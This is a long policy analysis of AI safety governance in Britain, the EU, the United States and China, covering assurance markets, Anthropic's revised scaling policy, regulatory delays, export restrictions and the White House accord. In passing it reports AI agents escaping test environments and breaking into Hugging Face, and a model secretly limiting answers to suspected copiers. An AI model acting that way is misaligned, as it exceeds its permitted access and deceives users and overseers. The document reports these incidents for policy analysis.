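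They don't expect companies to create this demand on their own. They recommend a three-year plan for mandatory safety standards where the risks are significant, and compare these with the emissions standards that brought investment into British climate technology. They add that a law that only required companies to report emissions would have produced far less innovation. This reverses policy sequencing, because the standards would come early and help build the industry.

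The British government chose gentler measures, none of which obliges anyone to buy assurance. Under its roadmap, a consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics for assurance professionals, describe the skills they need and work out what information they require from the companies they examine. An £11 million fund will support new methods of assuring highly capable AI. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had asked for £50 million in prizes and similar payments for results, plus £10 million in grants. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards, while techUK, which represents technology companies, leads the industry advisory group.

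A larger market might not provide better protection either. DSIT admits that the quality of what British firms sell is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report that found that 38 per cent of the AI governance tools it examined contained measures that could themselves lead to harm.

### Demand without a legal duty

Two of the 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that without regulation and liability, companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* attributed this view to interviewees generally, but most of the discussion was about what could drive the industry when governments were deregulating. Many interviewees would also gain from compulsory audits, which one wanted to begin in 2027. The finding is more useful as an account of how the market works than as a measure of how many people share that view.

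Some demand comes from ordinary business. A consulting firm asked a supplier to complete an intensive certification process, and the certificate helped the supplier win work from the firm's competitors. But much of the demand that looks voluntary is a response to law. One interviewee said that large companies fear fines from financial regulators or exclusion from the European market, so they ask for assurance even when nobody requires it. Two interviewees thought the market worked best in industries that governments already regulate heavily. DSIT likewise found that specialised assurance firms sell mainly to finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals.

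### What happened to Anthropic's reputation

Anthropic presents itself as a safety company more than its rivals do, so its history is a useful test of whether markets reward a reputation for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, it would have paused both development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its safety targets became public goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review it in some circumstances. The change gives the public more information but removes the clearest limit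 on what the company may do.

Anthropic's reasons for loosening its voluntary limits included ambiguous tests, the difficulty of acting alone, and a political shift "toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". This supports critics of the competitiveness frame, since the company had hoped those limits would lead to laws. Yet in the same announcement, Anthropic said it would keep arguing for government action, partly on grounds of economic competitiveness.

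Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the highest safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, and it deserves some credit for refusing to. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. If customers paid enough extra for restraint, a company could afford to do so.

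Anthropic's revenue had grown quickly by August, which suggests that customers didn't mind the change. This doesn't prove that buyers ignored the pledge, because better models could have outweighed any loss of trust.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, and says Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Hiscott and Hendrycks write that their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that they also included a well-known advocate of faster AI development who uses the online name Beff Jezos. People with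 such different aims could all distrust Anthropic without agreeing on what it should do.

Anthropic's public explanations answer some of the charges. The statement says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but Anthropic announced the February change and gave its reasons at length. However, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. The charge of self-interest is harder to settle, because outsiders can't easily check Amodei's claim that the company has sacrificed revenue for its mission without knowing what it would otherwise have earned.

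The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised this way. Investors may have bought shares because of Anthropic's growth and ignored its safety record. But critics and supporters of a race to the top both assume that a reputation for safety is worth money, though they disagree about whether a company has to be safe to keep that reputation.

The car industry offers both encouragement and a warning. Groves and colleagues compare Volvo's seat belts with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company marketed as low-emission until American regulators found in 2015 that software was making them look cleaner during tests. Anthropic's case is quite different, because it published its change of policy. But Volkswagen's customers had paid for a reputation the cars didn't deserve, and they found out only because a regulator checked.

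### Prices and spending that would settle the question

Prices would provide the best evidence of whether markets reward safety. A developer could offer randomly chosen business customers the same model with and without an independent safety certificate, and see how much more they would pay for the certified one. It should test certificates for reliability and data protection separately from certificates for safeguards that protect people other than the customer. If customers paid extra only for reliability and data protection, competition would make products more dependable but would do little about catastrophic risk.

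Sales records could show whether developers lose business when they behave badly. OpenAI's customers had a reason to leave after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's had one after February. Researchers could compare each company's monthly sales to each customer with those of rivals whose models were about equally capable. If insurers charged careful developers less to cover harm to third parties, that would also be evidence that markets reward safety.

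Developers would also have to publish their safety spending by type of risk. The important figure is how much they spend on preventing harms when neither customers nor the law requires it, and researchers would need to see whether that amount keeps up with spending on capability. Assurance firms could report what share of their income comes from clients legally required to buy their services. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so researchers could compare employers there with similar employers in cities that have no such law. If employers elsewhere bought almost as many audits, the market would need less regulation than most of the current evidence suggests.

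## British and European AI policy under the competitiveness argument

Britain and the European Union both created their main AI safety measures before growth became the leading argument in their AI policy. Comparing the periods before and after that shift gives a rough test of the five mechanisms of dilution, which include defining risk more narrowly and replacing limits with incentives. The test is rough because the shift came in the winter of 2024–25, just as Donald Trump returned to office and his administration began pressing both governments to regulate less.

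### Britain's institute changes its name

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers gave it a broad remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the remote chance that people would lose control of AI altogether. It had no power over companies, so developers chose whether to let its staff test their models.

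On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

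The UK government also appealed to growth in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers announced a new team to study criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, they wanted similar deals with other companies as a step towards "turbocharging productivity".

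The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, sided with Kyle. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the institute had focused on security from the start.

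Research on loss of control continued. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That April the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It even kept some work on social effects, including a large experiment on how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

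In November 2026 the institute wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter. Burnham then warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also describes the latest funding, which covers much more than the institute.

| | Before February 2025 | From February 2025 to December 2026 |
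|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce surprises | Protect national security and fight crime, so that AI can help the economy grow |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute | £200 million, then another £500 million, shared with cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils |
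| Published work | Tests of new models, and free testing software | The same, plus tests for self-copying and a letter on AI that improves itself |
| Risks covered | Bias, misinformation, misuse and loss of control | Crime, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with no focus on bias |

The definition of risk narrowed, as the critics predicted. Bias in a hiring system mostly harms applicants, who didn't buy the system and aren't a concern of the security services. But the institute kept working on the danger of losing control of AI, which customers weren't paying to prevent in 2025 either. The growth argument may even have protected this research. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a plan for economic growth, recommended that the government continue to support the institute and expand its work.

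The turn to security has also produced some measurable risk reduction. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, reported to Parliament in October that two pilot projects had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He is also considering how a bill on cyber security could cover loss of control. But the AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, objected to one part of the security work, a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because it saw this as a move towards military use of models that are themselves vulnerable to attack.

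### The missing AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the promise in more cautious terms, but the government had not introduced the legislation by December 2026. That September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The government told them a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

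In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison reflects poorly on his own government, because the factory inspectors had a law to enforce and could enter any mill, whereas the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists but no right to inspect anything.

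Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Reynolds also said that passing a law would not make the risks "go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

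The best available figures support his argument only modestly. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has no AI law, so even if the EU's strict AI Act explained the whole difference, it would have affected only 4 releases in 100. But those four could include the most important models, and compulsory testing before release would be more demanding than most of what the EU requires.

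Refusing to legislate does not guarantee access either. Britain had passed no law, yet Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with AI companies and the American government to "retain" the institute's early access. The Labour MP Liam Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law would be narrower than one that tried to slow development in California, so Reynolds's objection that no single country can regulate the race is weaker against it.

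Britain is therefore a fairly clear example of a government keeping the measures that place little burden on companies and dropping the burdensome one. It also comes close to the critics' prediction that voluntary arrangements would displace limits. Officials now treat the institute's access, which companies can withdraw, as a reason not to create a regulator. Burnham has offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, the kind of voluntary service Matt Davies warned about in 2024. However, no evidence has emerged that a company dictated what the institute studied.

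Ministers may still get a binding limit through another route. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies. Smith, who opposes the amendment, writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model. The government describes a more limited aim of learning how AI-related incidents happen and stopping them from recurring. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, consultation and secondary legislation will settle the details.

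In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. So the appeal to security narrowed the institute's remit, but it may lead to legal powers that the promise of an AI bill did not produce. Those powers might not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only in its own research, since no British hospital or energy company would depend on it.

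Britain is seeking international cooperation on AI safety, which doesn't fit the prediction that such cooperation would become harder to justify. Burnham has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants the group, which includes China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that would keep humans in control of AI, require developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He is also offering the institute's expertise to other governments. *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), by the former technology secretary Liz Kendall, likewise combines a warning about national decline with a demand that humans stay in control.

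### Trust as a European selling point

The before-and-after comparison is harder to make in the EU, because competitiveness was part of the argument for its AI rules from the beginning. In 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy and agreed on a plan with national governments. The plan suggested that leading the world on ethics could give European businesses a competitive advantage. In 2019 an expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and privacy.

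The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, turned much of this into law. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes a longer list of uses as "high-risk", including analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage their risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents.

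The theory was that trust would increase adoption. According to official statistics, the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so most of the businesses that adopted AI evidently hadn't been waiting for them. The rules might still affect adoption in hospitals or courts, where mistakes do more harm.

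Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi changed the argument with his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. He estimated that the EU needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year, and warned that overlapping technology rules, including the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, were holding European companies back. Trust was supposed to be a selling point for Europe, but Draghi treated the cost of the rules as a disadvantage. This gave officials who had supported the rules for economic reasons an economic reason to relax them.

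Governments had used the Bletchley summit to discuss catastrophic risks, but the largest announcements at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the EU would mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports that the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity". British officials also thought it said too little about national security, so they were not simply rejecting safety.

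That same week the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It said it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament. Of all the European changes, this one most clearly removed a limit, because it set no later date for the limit to return.

### What the amended Act requires

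In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws. The EU's governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the result as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin.

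| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
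| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Leaseurope's notice to the leasing industry gives the new deadlines for high-risk AI systems, and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the deadline for marking content. The amended Act also bans AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two other changes that could reduce harm. Companies have more legal scope to process personal data to detect bias, and the Commission's AI Office has a larger role in enforcement.

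### Weakened or made workable

Supporters of the changes say that the Act would have failed on its original timetable. Technical standards are supposed to tell companies what counts as, for example, adequate human oversight, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems are high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, these delays made businesses concerned about the August 2026 date. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the governments' stated aim was greater legal certainty and more consistent enforcement across the EU. The law firm DLA Piper concludes that the new regulation neither suspends the Act nor amounts to wholesale deregulation. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, likewise says in *Digital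 Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach is intact.

Critics see a rollback, and more than 100 civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package as an attack on digital rights. Their case is strongest on the Act's transitional rule, which mostly exempts a high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin until its maker changes the design significantly. A bank could start using a new loan-scoring system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years. The delay therefore postpones protection by 16 months and increases the number of systems that may never have to comply.

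The two sides disagree mainly about how well the rules would have worked without standards. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a month, and the finished rules would prevent half of these mistakes. If the rules would have worked equally well without standards, the 16-month delay would harm 8,000 people. If companies guessing at the requirements would have prevented only a tenth of the mistakes, it would harm 1,600. These numbers are invented, and the EU hasn't published real ones.

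One detail of the final law supports the critics. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start soon after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Governments and the Parliament instead fixed the start at those latest dates. This gave companies certainty, but the rules will no longer start earlier if the standards are ready early. Lawmakers could have kept the start date tied to the standards if missing standards had been the only concern.

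### What caused the European delay

The EU needed some kind of delay because the standards were late, but that doesn't explain the delay's length or why the Commission changed its mind. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly ruled out any pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying those rules. By then it had learned more about how late the standards were, but the sequence suggests that the competitiveness argument and industry lobbying made officials more willing to grant a long delay.

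American pressure probably mattered less to this part of the Act. The Trump administration had criticised European technology rules and threatened tariffs over them, but American AI companies had most to gain from weaker rules on general-purpose models, and those rules were not delayed. The longest delays apply to systems that European banks, employers and manufacturers build or use. American influence is more likely in the case of the liability directive because of when the Commission dropped it, though several European governments and companies had opposed the directive for their own reasons.

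Britain narrowed its definition of serious risk, but the EU did not. In July 2025, after the turn to competitiveness, the Commission used a new code of practice to tell developers of general-purpose models to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. However, the protections the EU postponed mostly concern job applicants, borrowers and students, and the British institute stopped focusing on bias against much the same people. In both places, protection against catastrophe lasted better than protection against unfair decisions. Critics would expect almost the reverse if paying customers decided which risks counted.

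The EU relaxed a limit without repealing it, as it did with its emissions targets for cars. Governments have also resisted some of the simplification. They were due to vote on 29 June on the rest of the Digital Omnibus, including changes to data protection law, but postponed the vote because they disagreed about its content, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Britain's competitiveness argument is harder to separate from its dependence on the United States. Growth was already Labour's main theme before Trump took office, and it explains much of the language of the renaming. The case against an AI law depends instead on Britain having no frontier developer and relying on American companies for models. Even a British government that cared only about safety might hesitate to pass a law if it believed this would stop its scientists from testing those models before release.

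### Two decisions to come

In Britain, the best evidence will come from how ministers use the AI clause in the cyber security bill, if Parliament passes it. They could limit the regulations to incident reports from hospitals and power companies, which would put almost no burden on AI developers. Or they could require developers to test their models for loss of control and accept inspection. A company might then threaten to withhold its next model from the institute. If ministers gave way, critics would have their clearest British example of a government giving up a legal limit to keep voluntary access. If ministers held firm and the company complied, Reynolds's main argument would lose most of its force.

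The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems are due to take effect on 2 December 2027. If the standards for those systems are ready by then, the rules start on time and regulators enforce them, the 2026 amendments will look like a practical fix. If the EU postpones the rules again after the standards are published, it could not blame the standards bodies, and the delay would suggest that it enforces its rules only when they don't seem to slow growth.

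## American and Chinese AI policy under national rivalry

The United States and China are competing for first place in AI, whereas Britain and the EU worried about falling behind, so the argument from national power weighs more heavily in American and Chinese policy. A before-and-after comparison is also less clear-cut, because the Biden administration was already restricting China's access to AI chips in 2022. The main American change came in 2025, when the Trump administration made dominance in AI its stated policy aim. In China, the noticeable change came in the autumn of 2026, when companies began to publish safety tests, which they had rarely done before.

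### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's job as defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. Like its British counterpart, the institute relied on companies' consent. It signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to gain access to their models, according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

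On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation, pro-science". The centre stayed within NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He also wanted it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

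Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had proposed a tax credit for AI security, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had promised both that the centre would keep AI secure to national standards and that those standards would no longer limit innovators.

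The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the new name. In June 2025 many officials considered loss of control speculative, so a centre that followed Lutnick's instruction strictly could have ignored it. AI agents' escapes in summer 2026 demonstrated the risk, but an agency that waits for such evidence starts work after the first harm.

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Anthropic cites its DeepSeek tests, which found weak safeguards against malicious requests, in arguing for an American lead. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how often it can build a complete attack from it. Publishing the weaknesses of a foreign competitor's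 product benefits American companies, but it also helps defenders prepare for attacks. The work would become suspect if CAISI published faults in Chinese models but withheld similar faults in American ones.

Some members of Congress define the danger almost entirely by a model's country of origin. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The report found that these models are widely used across the American economy and compared them to the Huawei equipment that American phone companies later had to remove at great public expense. Its first recommendation is to "Build the American Alternative". That would make the United States less dependent on China, but criminals could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model just as easily. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler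 (2026) rejects both banning advanced Chinese models outright and ignoring their risks.

### Eighteen days offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation of AI. Ten days later his administration imposed one of the harshest restrictions any government has placed on an AI product.

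Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and the letter followed within about a day. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

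The appeal to national security had produced a hard limit, but the limit reflected the rivalry more than the risk. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the models with the same faulty safeguards, while a Canadian hospital could not have used them to look for security flaws in its own software.

Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, criticised the order in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. The White House had planned to let American companies and agencies use advanced AI to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible before adversaries had equally good tools. Ferren cites estimates that Chinese models are three to eight months behind. If those are right, 18 days offline used up 7 to 20 per cent of the time available. Defenders still had older models, so they lost only part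 of the benefit of those days.

Ferren also thinks the order damaged foreign trust in American AI. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that it showed the danger of relying on American models. This weakens the case that safety measures make a country's products more trusted, because foreign hospitals and banks also need to know that they won't suddenly lose access. Ferren assigns some of the blame to Anthropic, which had apologised the day before the letter because Fable 5 secretly limited its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. Carney's warning is evidence of alarm but not of lost sales, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast by August.

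The order's legal basis was doubtful too. The government relied on a 2018 export-control law and on rules that can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export. But according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the government could use its models.

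Whether or not that suspicion is right, Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models and can impose proportionate remedies. He answers the objection that companies might capture such an agency by arguing that in June, without one, a private company's unvalidated claims determined what the public could use. Amazon's motives were hard to judge from outside because it has invested in Anthropic but also sells competing models. The executive branch made the order without a new vote in Congress and could lift it the same way, as with the Biden administration's climate rules.

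### The accord and its deadlines

In August the White House introduced a gentler, voluntary framework under which developers can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026). The framework would not have caught the OpenAI agents that escaped during testing in July. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that the White House had disclosed too little about its testing for outsiders to judge whether it was rigorous or fair.

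The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is broader than its name suggests. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and should stop them from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from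 all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

These commitments cover more than Lutnick's three examples of demonstrable risk. The wording on unintended hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. In this case, the official definition of risk widened under national rivalry, although it took a series of accidents.

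*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration agreed to on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety team among its own staff to keep watch on its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical controls it will introduce, and when |
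| 31 January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check its progress |

All of this is voluntary. Trump told reporters in September that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The December dates did not make the accord binding. Semafor's report on them, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still calls it a "nonbinding accord".

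A company could meet every December deadline by appointing someone, signing a contract and making an announcement. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. Khlaaf and West's complaint about safety cases also applies here, because each developer still sets its own target.

The auditors' independence is another weak point. Nguyen notes that AI companies have often paid the same outside reviewers for other testing work, and have hired away their staff with better pay. He wants the companies to fund a separate non-profit body that would pay and certify evaluators. Listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but a law defines what those auditors must do and a regulator inspects their work. AI auditors have no such law or regulator, although Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let some outside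 reviewers publish findings without editorial control.

The accord could still improve practice at the weaker companies. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade. If xAI hires a competent auditor and follows the auditor's advice, the risk from its models should fall, whatever the legal status of the promise.

Supporters of policy sequencing can also cite the accord's acknowledgment that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering such a law. But the accord sets no date for a decision, and opponents of a law could use the accord, as they could a tax credit, as a reason to wait.

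### State laws and federal bills

The binding American rules on frontier developers come from the states. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, compares the three main laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the audit rule.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
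| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Supporters of these laws argue that they exist while Congress debates, and that they make companies produce evidence a stricter law would need. Illinois will eventually require the kind of outside audit that the White House only requests. Opponents say that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China, though the three laws overlap so much that one compliance team could handle most of the work. A stronger criticism is that the laws mainly require companies to publish information, report to regulators and undergo audits. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, a trivial sum for Anthropic, which earned more than that every ten minutes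 in August.

Congress could go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), lawmakers had made three major proposals by early December, each of which would let a Commerce Department regulator evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have more flexibility but companies would know less about what could get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so if the evidence were unclear, the developer would bear the burden of delay rather than the government.

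The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. This approach fits the events of 2026 best, because several of the worst failures happened before release, when a licence to sell would not have mattered. It is also the most intrusive of the three, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

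None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some of them and allowed the government to block a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web reported in October that, after safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Critics of the competitiveness frame expect the companies that benefit from AI policy to shape the rules, and Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, fairly plainly tried to do so with this draft.

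### China widens its definition of risk

Chinese developers already faced binding rules that Americans did not. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes a formal registry of AI services, with security assessments and a list of the kinds of content regulators want to censor. A national standard, translated by the American research centre CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tells developers how to keep personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of their training data. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts amid cutthroat competition between Chinese companies. Domestic competition may therefore weaken Chinese rules more than rivalry with the United States does.

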